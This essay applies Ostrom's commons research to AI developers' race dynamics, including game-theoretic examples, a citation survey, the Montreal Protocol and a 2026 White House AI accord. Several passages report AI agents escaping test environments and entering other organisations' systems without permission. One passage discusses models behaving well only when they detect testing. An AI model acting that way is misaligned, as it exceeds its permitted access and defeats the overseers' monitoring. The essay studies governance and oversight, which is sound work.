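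Proof that the pessimist is holding back would not help, because the optimist would take advantage of that restraint. Evidence that raises the optimist's estimate above 45% would help. Accidents sometimes raise such estimates. Altman called the escape of OpenAI's agents the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. A penalty also works, without changing anybody's estimate. If it lowers the optimist's payoff from building by 7 or more, the optimist no longer gains by building alone, and if it lowers that payoff by more than 8, the optimist does better to hold back whatever the pessimist does.

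Players also cannot see one another's estimates directly, so a developer who sincerely fears disaster sounds the same as one who exaggerates the danger to get rivals to slow down.

Agreement becomes even harder as the number of developers grows, because the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone. Suppose the danger is great enough that any developer who judged it correctly would hold back, but each of ten developers has a 10% chance of underestimating it badly enough to build anyway. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will build.

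## Why AI risk writing made little use of Ostrom

Developers who disagree about the danger need rules that all of them will keep, and Ostrom spent decades studying how people make such rules. Her work was easy to find. *Governing the Commons* came out in 1990, and she won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 2009. *Ostrom's central idea* (2012), a tribute posted the day she died, recommended the book to anyone interested in how collective action works in practice.

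Most of the best-known writing on AI races appeared after Ostrom's work. If it used Hardin's ideas but not hers, it left out much of the evidence against him. But we need to check whether it did this before we try to explain why.

### What the main works cite

Eight works make a reasonable sample. Armstrong and colleagues modelled the race in 2013, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" followed in 2014. *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about why institutions stay bad even when people can see their flaws. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, treated careful development as a collective-action problem among companies. The philosopher Toby Ord surveyed threats to humanity's future in *The Precipice* (2020), and Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to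 AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence to AI step by step.

The table shows whether each work names or cites the four theorists.

| Work | Hardin | Olson | Schelling | Ostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 version | No | No | No | No |
| *Superintelligence* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
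| "Meditations on Moloch" | No | No | Only in the phrase "Schelling points" | No |
| *Inadequate Equilibria* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Askell and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked | Yes | Not checked |
| *The Precipice* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
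| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Two influential texts left Ostrom out, and the other six may or may not have done so. This is weak evidence for a claim about a whole field.

The 2013 version of *Racing to the Precipice* has only seven references. Six are about AI, and the seventh is Bostrom's paper on information that does harm when it spreads. None comes from economics or political science, so the paper left out much more than Ostrom. The 2016 journal version, by Armstrong and colleagues, also cites *Superintelligence* and apparently Hardin's essay.

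Yet Ostrom's work is clearly relevant to the model. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They added that teams on better terms might also agree to take more precautions than they would at the Nash equilibrium. They did not explain what would make the teams keep such an agreement, a problem that Törbel addressed with fines and Valencia with a water court.

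Alexander's essay mentions Schelling points while explaining how a city as strange as Las Vegas came to exist. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without talking, because each expects the others to settle on it too. Alexander did not mention Hardin, Olson or Schelling's work on minimum coalitions, although his polluted lake works much like Hardin's pasture. He reached a similar problem through a poem, Bostrom's book and his own earlier arguments with libertarians, so it would be wrong to accuse him of following Hardin and ignoring Ostrom.

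Some researchers then started from the "Moloch" essay. Armstrong wrote in 2014 that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that had published the race model, might do some research on the idea. A reader who learned about collective action this way would not have come across Hardin's essay or the evidence against it.

Askell and colleagues were closer to the older literature. They took their definition of a collective-action problem from the philosopher Jon Elster, who derived it from Schelling's 1978 book. Elster's version describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues required only that each person does better by not cooperating given what they expect the others to do, so their definition also covers the stag hunt.

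They also listed five conditions that make cooperation among AI companies more likely: the companies trust one another, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose a lot if none do, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that exploits the others' restraint gains little. Apart from trust, these are all features of the payoffs, whereas Ostrom's principles describe institutions that can change payoffs. But two of the paper's four strategies, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards, are close to Ostrom's monitoring and sanctions.

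### Writers who did use her work

Computer scientists had used Ostrom's design principles before Alexander wrote his essay. In 2012 Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis translated six of the eight into formal logic, as rules for software agents that draw on a shared resource. In their simulations, the principles helped the agents' institutions last. They were studying how to design computer systems whose parts compete for resources, and their agents were far simpler than the AI that worried Bostrom.

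*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, drew on Ostrom to set out a research programme on how AI systems and people could cooperate. The physicist Michael Nielsen has drawn on her in his essays. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology, has also drawn on her. Its founders, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, wrote in 2023 about the "digital commons", the freely available text and images that companies train AI on.

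Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, built Ostrom's design principles into a theory of how companies can govern AI agents. The theory addresses how to keep agents, human or artificial, working for the organisation instead of for some narrower goal. Harré treats the principles as ways of changing the game that the agents play, and works through an example that adds graduated sanctions to a prisoner's dilemma. In the game with the caps, for instance, a player gains 1 by keeping their cap whatever the other does. With fines of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the first three offences, the player would still gain 0.5 from the first, but would gain nothing from the second and lose 0.5 on the third.

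Members of online forums about AI risk have reviewed *Governing the Commons* too. One reviewer turned to it because *Inadequate Equilibria* explained how people get stuck but offered no general way out. He was struck by Ostrom's account of water basins near Los Angeles, where users treated rule-making as a project with a budget, rather like building a dam. The estimated cost in one basin was $450,000. Some readers were enthusiastic, and one was surprised that so few people had commented.

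These exceptions show that some people concerned with AI knew of Ostrom. But Pitt and his co-authors applied her work to software agents, Huang and Siddarth to training data, and Harré to the inside of a company. None of them used it to ask whether rival developers could agree to slow down.

### Possible reasons for the omission

AI risk writers may have made little use of Ostrom partly because most people outside her field were not reading her either. *Elinor Ostrom, Governing the Commons*, a handbook chapter on the book, says that few political theorists have read it or used its insights, because at first glance it seems to have little to do with normative questions. The chapter also criticises theorists for assuming, without argument, that the nation-state is the main unit of analysis. Resilience's 2013 review, *Governing the Commons by Elinor Ostrom*, complains that the three models Ostrom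 examined had become a dogma that people used as a substitute for thought. If neglect of her work was that common, its neglect in two texts about AI needs little special explanation.

Another possibility is that AI risk writers came from the wrong disciplines. People often describe these writers' background as economics, evolutionary theory and decision theory, with little political science. Economics is the weakest part of this explanation. Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics, and according to *Elinor Ostrom's Governing the Commons*, an article from the Mercatus Center, she changed how economists think about common-pool resources. A writer who knew recent economics well would have been more likely to come across her work. The references in the 2013 race model suggest too little contact with economics.

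Decision theory is a better candidate explanation. Carlsmith describes a simplified picture of the world, which he associates with Yudkowsky, where agents with fixed goals compete for power until one or more of them win. He thinks this picture makes political lessons about pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances harder to see. It would also make Ostrom's findings hard to see. The villagers she describes have goals and compete, but Törbel differs from an overgrazed pasture because of its rules about hay, timber and fines. A description of each villager's goals and power would leave those rules out.

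Evolutionary theory could have led writers to Ostrom. A paper she wrote with the biologist David Sloan Wilson and Michael Cox, published in 2013 after her death, connected her principles to natural selection among groups. Harré makes a similar connection with the Price equation, which divides the change in a population into the effects of selection between groups and within them.

The two can have opposite effects. Suppose one group of 100 has 80 cooperators and another group of 100 has 20. Members of the first group do better because they have more cooperators to help them, but in both groups free riders do better than cooperators.

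| | Group with 80 cooperators | Group with 20 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Offspring per free rider | 2.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 168 of 220 | 18 of 130 | 186 of 350 |
| Change in cooperators' share | 80% to 76% | 20% to 14% | 50% to 53% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the more cooperative group grows faster. If the groups never split or mixed, free riders would eventually take over both. Rules that penalise free riders would slow or stop that takeover, so a group with such rules could outgrow its rivals. Cooperation helps the group that practises it, unlike the art that Alexander's rats lose, which does nothing for the sect that keeps it. A writer thinking about evolution could therefore have arrived at Ostrom's subject, the rules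 that sustain cooperation.

The disciplines of the writers who did use Ostrom are mixed evidence for this explanation. Dafoe is a political scientist, which fits, but Nielsen is a physicist, and Pitt and Harré work in engineering and computer science.

A third explanation is that these writers were arguing about the state and the market, which leaves little room for villagers who govern themselves. Alexander's essay supports this. He described the choice between libertarian and authoritarian politics as a trade-off between traps and tyranny, and illustrated the authoritarian answer with Saudi Arabia, where one man is in charge. Ostrom had argued in the opening chapter of her book that this choice was too narrow.

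However, Alexander did not keep strictly to those two options. He also imagined students who shun classmates for cheating, and called this a sort of government because it has a rule and a way of enforcing it. In Ostrom's terms, the students are monitoring one another and imposing a mild sanction. Alexander had noticed self-government but cited no one who had studied it. The explanation fits Askell and colleagues even less well. They credited a mixture of government regulation, self-regulation, liability law and market pressure with keeping drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety.

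Expecting a single decisive event would also make Ostrom's work seem less relevant, because the institutions she studied depend on people meeting again. A Törbel family that sent too many cows up the mountain would still need the pasture and its neighbours the following summer. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, modelled a race that is run only once. Askell and colleagues observed that much discussion of AI races assumed a definite finishing line. They thought the case for one was speculative, and that companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They also recognised that very rapid progress could make development more like a game played only once, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

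The expectation of a decisive event is a good explanation for why the race model made little use of Ostrom, but it doesn't fit most of "Meditations on Moloch". The fish farmers in that essay share a lake and earn their profits month after month, which is close to the situations Ostrom studied, and its rats compete for generations. *Gradual Disempowerment* would be a useful test because it describes a slow loss of control with no single moment of takeover. If it does not cite Ostrom either, this expectation cannot be the whole explanation.

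The essay's ending suggests a different reason, which is that a singleton seemed to solve the problem. Carlsmith compares Alexander's Gardener with Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", in which somebody uses AI to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example was burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he said he did not advocate it. Someone who expects one act or one ruler to end the competition has little reason to study how groups such as Ostrom's fishermen share a resource.

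At least some readers understood the options as single powers above all the competitors. In *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a conversation between two members of a local discussion group, one speaker took Alexander's remedy to be a superintelligent AI and proposed world government as the alternative for people who did not expect such an AI.

Alexander's words support the singleton explanation more directly than they support the other explanations, but they are evidence only about him. *Racing to the Precipice* does not propose a singleton, although Bostrom, who introduced the term, co-wrote it. Even Alexander's text shows only what he concluded, not why he left Ostrom out. He may have read her and decided that a Gardener made her findings unnecessary, or he may never have thought of her.

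That uncertainty also applies to the most flattering explanation, that these writers knew Ostrom's work and judged it inapplicable. They would have had reason to, since she limited her cases to renewable resources within one country. One reader of the forum review raised the same doubt, asking what would correspond to her farmers' arrangements in global warming or an arms race between countries. So people in these circles considered the objection, at least after 2017.

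But neither Alexander nor Armstrong and colleagues made it in the works that left her out. A writer who had considered a Nobel laureate's evidence and rejected it would often spend a sentence explaining why, particularly in an essay as long as Alexander's. The omission is therefore weak evidence, but it slightly favors the view that they did not have her in mind over the view that they had dismissed her. Only their drafts, letters or recollections could settle what they knew. Their reasons for leaving her out would not show whether her findings apply to AI developers, because a writer can overlook evidence that would not have helped.

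## Whether findings from local commons carry over to AI developers

Ostrom asked early on whether her findings would hold for larger problems. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, she and Michael McGinnis argued that research on small groups is relevant to cooperation between countries, because local and global commons have the same underlying logic. A government that lets its fleet overfish the ocean is in much the same position as a herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues were more guarded in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), writing that global problems "clearly erode the confidence" with which anyone can build on local successes. The two views are compatible, because countries can face the same temptation as villagers and still lack their means of resisting it.

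### Six obstacles

Ostrom and colleagues listed six obstacles with problems such as climate change and species loss in mind. AI developers face some of these obstacles more than others.

Scale is the mildest obstacle to applying findings from local commons to AI developers. Larger groups find it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. Six billion people shared the atmosphere in 1999, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. But billions of people bear the risk from those models, and Ostrom's original study excluded cases where users could do major harm to outsiders. Having few developers makes it easier for them to agree, but it doesn't give everyone else at risk a say in the agreement.

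Cultural diversity makes it harder for people to find shared interests. The leading American companies have little trouble with this because they hire from one another and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, but it is a serious obstacle between the United States and China. Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

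Global resources also affect one another. Climate change destroys habitats, so protecting species requires dealing with the climate too. AI is at least as closely connected to other issues. A limit on the computing power that companies use for training would also affect cloud providers and armies, and developers could respond by using more computing power to run the models they already have.

Accelerating change is a much worse obstacle for AI than for a fishery. Ostrom and colleagues warned that learning by doing becomes harder when past lessons no longer fit current problems. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, observed that local institutions that have protected resources for centuries often fail when change is rapid. According to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, most institutions, including governments, can't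 keep up with AI. Alanya's fishermen took more than ten years to find a rule that worked. If a given amount of computing power could accomplish twice as much each year, a fixed cap on it would allow about a thousand times as much after ten years. However, fishermen can't slow the changes that disrupt their fishery, while an AI slowdown would control the speed of change itself. If it worked, its members would have more time to correct their rules.

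A treaty also binds only the countries that consent to it, so a government can hold out for special privileges. This need not matter for companies in one country, because their government can bind them all by law, though the US government may not want to. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The need for both countries to consent adds little difficulty between the United States and China, since neither is likely to slow down much without the other. It would matter more if a dozen countries had frontier developers.

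The last obstacle to applying these findings to AI developers is that there is only one planet to experiment on. People who ruined a local resource could sometimes move to another. Most AI accidents would also leave people somewhere to go, but losing control of a superintelligence might not.

### Stern's revised principles

In *Design principles for global commons*, Paul Stern (2011) of the US National Research Council examined how far the eight design principles apply to global resources and new technologies. Stern treated risky technologies as "common-pool hazards", meaning that people other than the users may suffer the harm. Specialists in such risks had made as little use of Ostrom's work as the writers on AI races. According to Berge and van Laerhoven (2011), in *Governing the Commons for two decades*, Stern pointed out that a recent book on risk governance had 60 pages of references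 and none to her work.

| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | Stern's change or main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | Nobody can draw a useful boundary around a global resource or its users |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | It is hard to say which conditions matter, or to enforce rules worldwide |
| Users help change the rules | Yes | Everyone affected should take part, not only the users |
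| Accountable monitors | Yes | Monitors should be independent of the main users and answer to everyone affected |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Those who do the damage and those who suffer it often live under different governments |
| Cheap conflict resolution | Yes | The parties have no common political system, and some are not yet born |
| Right to organise | Yes | Authorities should give users active help, but may have to stop them pushing costs on to others |
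| Several layers of governance | Yes | The same as for the right to organise |

Stern added four principles. People who manage a resource should invest in science, because they can't tell what to monitor if they don't understand the resource. They should also combine scientific analysis with public discussion, use several types of institution together, and plan for the rules to change. Stern warned that when the science is uncertain, users are tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true; AI developers have the same temptation.

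Stern's reason for dropping boundaries applies only partly to AI. He was thinking of resources with millions or billions of users, whereas a government could list every company that trains models above a certain size. But if a company published its model's weights, anyone could run and modify the model, including people outside the listed companies. Publication is irreversible, and Stern's advice on carbon dioxide suggests how rules could account for that. Because the gas warms the planet for centuries, he favoured budgets for total emissions over several decades instead of a target for a single year. For published weights, similarly, a test before release would fit better than a fine afterwards.

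The change to participation matters most. In Törbel, the families who made the rules also suffered if the grass ran out. AI developers could have clear membership, good monitors, fair fines and a quick way to settle disputes, and still agree to take risks that the rest of the world would refuse. Stern's worry about monitoring also applies. The biggest users of a global resource are often best placed to measure their own use, but they have reason to under-report it.

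AI developers resemble users of both the local and the global commons that Stern compares. They are few and know what they are doing, like Ostrom's villagers, whereas a driver hardly notices adding to climate change. But they also impose much of the risk on other people, as polluters do, and the system they affect is hard to predict. Checking each of Stern's concerns separately is therefore more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is local or global. David Rozas and colleagues did this for shared digital projects such as Wikipedia, in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*. They kept Stern's concern about cultural differences but dropped his concern about learning, because these communities can learn from experience.

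### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful agreement to protect a global commons also involved few producers. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them altogether. Every country has now joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

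The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The agency put the benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at nearly $3.6 trillion under the treaty and nearly $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated these benefits fiftyfold. The countries were therefore what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone.

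The producers could also accept an agreement. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and a treaty that removed them would create a market for more expensive substitutes.

Factories could still move to countries outside the treaty, so the members agreed to stop buying CFCs from those countries. They later agreed to stop selling CFCs to them and to refuse their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these restrictions by joining or by showing that it kept to the same limits. Each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners, whereas in Schelling's game a free rider earns more with each player who cooperates. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

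The negotiators also avoided the need for unanimous consent. The treaty could take effect once 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the gases it covered had ratified it, so no small country could block it. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on gases already covered, and the decision binds them all.

AI differs from CFCs in several ways that make agreement harder. Customers didn't care which gas cooled their refrigerators, whereas AI customers want capability, which is also the source of much of the danger. Narrower systems could replace some powerful general ones, but a company that slows down has no equivalent to sell in the meantime. AI also makes up far more than 2% of Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue.

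The harm from CFCs was also easier to agree on than the risk from AI. In March 1988 a scientific panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making them. AI developers still disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. CFCs, unlike secret training runs, can also be detected by sampling the air, wherever they come from. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

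The Montreal Protocol's trade measures would be harder to copy for AI services, which customers can use over the internet. The treaty's members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and decided it was impractical. A ban on goods designed with AI from a country outside the agreement would raise the same difficulty. Chips are a better target because they are physical objects with few suppliers. But refusing to sell them works like the Montreal measures only if a country can get them by accepting the same limits as everyone else. A ban meant to preserve America's lead gives China no reason to accept those limits.

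### Where AI is easier than a fishery

Newcomers can keep entering a fishery because boats are cheap, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, which is easier than monitoring fish that move around out of sight.

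Cox and colleagues distinguished between monitoring the users of a resource and monitoring the resource itself. Only monitoring the users is easier for AI than for a fishery, though an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what its chips are doing. Biologists can estimate how many fish are left, but nobody has a good measure of how close AI is to becoming uncontrollable. Limits on chips could therefore be easy to enforce but set at the wrong level.

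AI developers also communicate constantly, unlike Hardin's herdsmen. Employees of rival companies signed the July statement together, their chief executives answer one another's essays in public, and the companies signed a voluntary accord in September. But in Ostrom's laboratory experiments, communication helped less when each player could do more damage by cheating, and a frontier developer that cheats can do a great deal of damage.

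### No second trial

People developed the institutions Ostrom studied by learning from failures. Alanya's fishermen could keep experimenting with rules because the fish kept coming back. The strongest objection to applying her findings to AI is that a catastrophe that killed or permanently disempowered humanity would leave nobody able to try a better rule. Commons researchers had already recognised this problem in other cases. Stern wrote that many global commons offer "no second chance", because extinct species do not return.

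The objection also undermines one of the main arguments for local self-government. Ostrom and colleagues argued that letting many groups try their own rules greatly reduces the risk of losing every resource in a region. If five villages each govern a separate lake, and each has a 20% chance of ruining it, there is a 67% chance that at least one lake is ruined but only a 0.03% chance that all five are. If five AI developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that affects everyone, the chance of losing everything is 67%, because one failure is enough, as with other weakest-link goods.

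The reply is that developers pass through less dangerous stages first, and things go wrong there too. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, the company paused its own training and other developers could see what had happened. Governments and companies can also test rules before they need them most. An inspection scheme that misses half the chips in a country does little harm while the models are still weak. Different governments can try different schemes at the same time without each building a more dangerous model. *The Challenge of Climate Change* similarly argues for many simultaneous efforts, because without them people may not begin to learn what works.

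The strength of this reply depends on how many small incidents occur before the first catastrophe. Suppose small incidents are ten times as common as catastrophes. If developers need only one incident to fix their rules, the chance that it comes before a catastrophe is 91%. If they need five, the chance is 62%. If incidents are only twice as common, the chance of five coming first is 13%. More capable systems can do more harm when they fail, so the ratio of incidents to catastrophes will probably fall as AI improves, and developers who respond slowly to early incidents may not see enough later ones before a catastrophe.

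To be useful, a warning also has to be about the danger that eventually causes harm. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people have generally managed technological risks better when they understood what causes the harm, even if the technology was new. The escape of OpenAI's agents exposed weaknesses in a test environment, which engineers know how to look for and repair. Engineers learned less from it about a system that behaves well under testing because it can tell it is being tested. If developers lose control in that way, years of successful inspections could make them more confident without reducing the risk.

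## Institutional analysis and polycentric governance applied to AI

How much developers learn from an accident depends on who has to report it, who may investigate and who can change the rules afterwards. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University built the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework to describe such arrangements piece by piece. An analyst can use the framework to identify what game people are in, but needs game theory or some other theory to predict what they will do.

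### The parts of a situation

The framework centres on the action situation, in which people interact and produce a result. Ostrom described an action situation by its participants, the positions they hold, the actions open to each position, the possible outcomes, the control each participant has over those outcomes, what the participants know, and the costs and benefits. Bill and Rose's exchange of caps is a simple action situation, with two participants in the same position and two actions each.

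Three outside conditions shape an action situation: the physical world, the community, and the rules in use. The physical conditions of a fishery, where the fish move around, differ from those of AI chips, which stay in buildings. Community matters because people who trust one another can manage with weaker rules. The rules in use are the ones people actually follow, which may differ from the written ones. Ostrom sorted the rules in use into seven kinds, one for each part of the action situation.

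| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example from Alanya's fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Licensed fisherman |
| Boundary | Who may take up or leave a role | The yearly list of eligible fishermen |
| Choice | What a person in that role must, may or must not do | Fish only at that day's site |
| Aggregation | How individual choices combine into a decision | A lottery assigns the starting sites |
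| Information | Who tells what to whom | The mayor and police receive the list of sites |
| Payoff | Rewards and penalties | Each fisherman keeps his own catch |
| Scope | Which outcomes the rules cover | Where people fish, but not how much they catch |

Different kinds of rule can solve the same problem. A fine of more than 1, which is a payoff rule, made Bill and Rose exchange caps. An aggregation rule can also do this. Under such a rule, a friend swaps the caps if both Bill and Rose hand theirs over, and otherwise returns any cap received. Bill then gets 2 if both hand over their caps and 1 if either refuses, so he can't lose by handing his over, and nobody has to punish anyone.

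In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Ostrom proposed a test for whether a statement is a rule. A rule specifies whom it covers, what they must, may or must not do, when it applies, and what happens to people who disobey. Crawford and Ostrom called a statement without the last part a norm. Törbel's limit on cows was a rule because breaking it brought a fine.

### The White House accord

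On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

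The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the companies should also keep their models from hacking into other systems.
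2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

These provisions address real failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models broke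 into other organisations' systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff and auditors could make such warnings harder to ignore.

The accord is entirely voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements and refers only vaguely to laws that might follow. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The table uses Ostrom's seven kinds of rule to sort the terms that Mascellino and Basu report.

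| Kind of rule | What the accord provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Control staff, internal checkers, an outside auditor and a board committee | Any role for the public, or for rivals as monitors |
| Boundary | Six signatories, with independent auditors and committees | Who counts as independent, and how other companies can join |
| Choice | Monitor the models, test the controls and fix problems | When a company must stop training or withhold a model |
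| Aggregation | Each company runs its own layers, and all six meet about standards | How the meetings reach decisions |
| Information | The board committee receives the reports | Whether anyone outside the company sees them |
| Payoff | A moral obligation | Any penalty or reward |
| Scope | Dangerous capabilities, alignment and unintended hacking | How fast companies develop AI, and with how much computing power |

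The four layers are norms by Crawford and Ostrom's test, because a company that neglects them faces no specified consequence. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, raised a different objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. One company could therefore give its auditor full access to training runs while another offered a few interviews, and both could say they had complied.

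Trump compared the document to "a constitution". Ostrom distinguished operational rules, which govern everyday conduct, from collective-choice rules, which govern how people change the operational ones, and constitutional rules, which settle who takes part in those choices. The four layers are operational rules. The agreement to meet comes closer to a constitution, but it needs a way to reach decisions. Suppose the public would accept a gap of up to three months between audits, and the shortest gaps the six companies would accept are 1, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. If all six have to agree, they will settle on 24 months. They could settle on 6 if four votes are enough, although a company that lost the vote could walk away from a voluntary accord.

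How much safer four layers are than one also depends on what each layer can see. Suppose that each layer misses one problem in five. If the layers look independently, only one problem in 625 gets past all four. But if the checkers, the auditor and the board see only what the control staff recorded, they miss everything the control staff missed, and one problem in five gets past all four.

No layer shows a company what its rivals are doing. In a stag hunt, the companies would need proof of one another's restraint, which they can't get from a report that stays in a rival's boardroom. As a response to the race, the accord is therefore closer to six separate promises than to a pact, and it doesn't commit anyone to slow down. Amodei, who had called earlier that month for slowing the frontier, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, by contrast, said the companies were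 "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The accord and the design principles

Ostrom's seven kinds of rule are a neutral way to describe an institution. Her eight design principles give some idea of whether it will last, though the reservations about AI described earlier apply.

| Design principle | Does the accord meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly | The six signatories are known, but Chinese developers and smaller American ones are outside |
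| Rules that fit local conditions, with fair costs | Partly | Each company can adapt its controls, but nothing sets its share of the cost |
| Users help change the rules | For companies only | They set standards together, while others who bear the risk have no seat |
| Accountable monitors | Partly | The auditors are independent but report to the board of the company they audit |
| Graduated sanctions | No | There is no penalty, small or large |
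| Cheap conflict resolution | No | No court or arbitrator decides whether a company has complied |
| Right to organise | Yes | The president signed the accord himself |
| Several layers of governance | Barely | All four layers are inside each company |

Monitoring is the most worrying of the partial cases. In Cox and colleagues' review, having monitors who answer to the users was among the features most strongly linked to success. But the accord's auditors answer to the company they audit, not to the rivals and bystanders its carelessness would harm.

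The missing sanctions could start small. A first breach might lead to a published notice, a second to an audit with wider access, and a third to the loss of government contracts. Nvidia, as a signatory, could impose a heavier penalty by delaying chip deliveries to a company that broke its commitments. But the accord does not give Nvidia this role, and Nvidia would lose sales by taking it on.

Federal law may supply a weak sanction that the accord lacks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the four layers might face a case. The penalty would be for false advertising, so a developer that said nothing about its controls would be harder to penalize.

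The accord could still succeed. Talk alone helped the groups in Ostrom's laboratory, and the accord brings rivals together to talk. It was barely two months old at the start of December. But the laboratory players could see after each round how much the group had taken from the pool, and the companies need equivalent information.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic offered a possible equivalent in September 2026, when it committed to embedded outside evaluators, who work inside a company but belong to another organisation. In the IAD framework, this creates a new position and, if the evaluators are allowed to speak to outsiders, a new information rule. These evaluators could also serve as the accord's outside layer.

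An ordinary auditor who visits for two weeks every six months is present for about 8% of the year. A risky experiment that lasts three days will probably fall between visits, in which case the auditor has to rely on the company's records. An embedded evaluator can ask the engineers about the experiment while they are running it, and can notice when people aren't following the written procedure.

The weakness of the arrangement is that evaluators who spend every day among a company's staff may come to share their outlook, and may depend on the company for access or pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied this kind of dependence among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, when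 the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

Rechecking would be harder for AI, because an AI model's intentions are harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions. The lesson about payment and appointment applies more easily, since an evaluator whom the company can't choose, pay or dismiss has less reason to overlook a problem.

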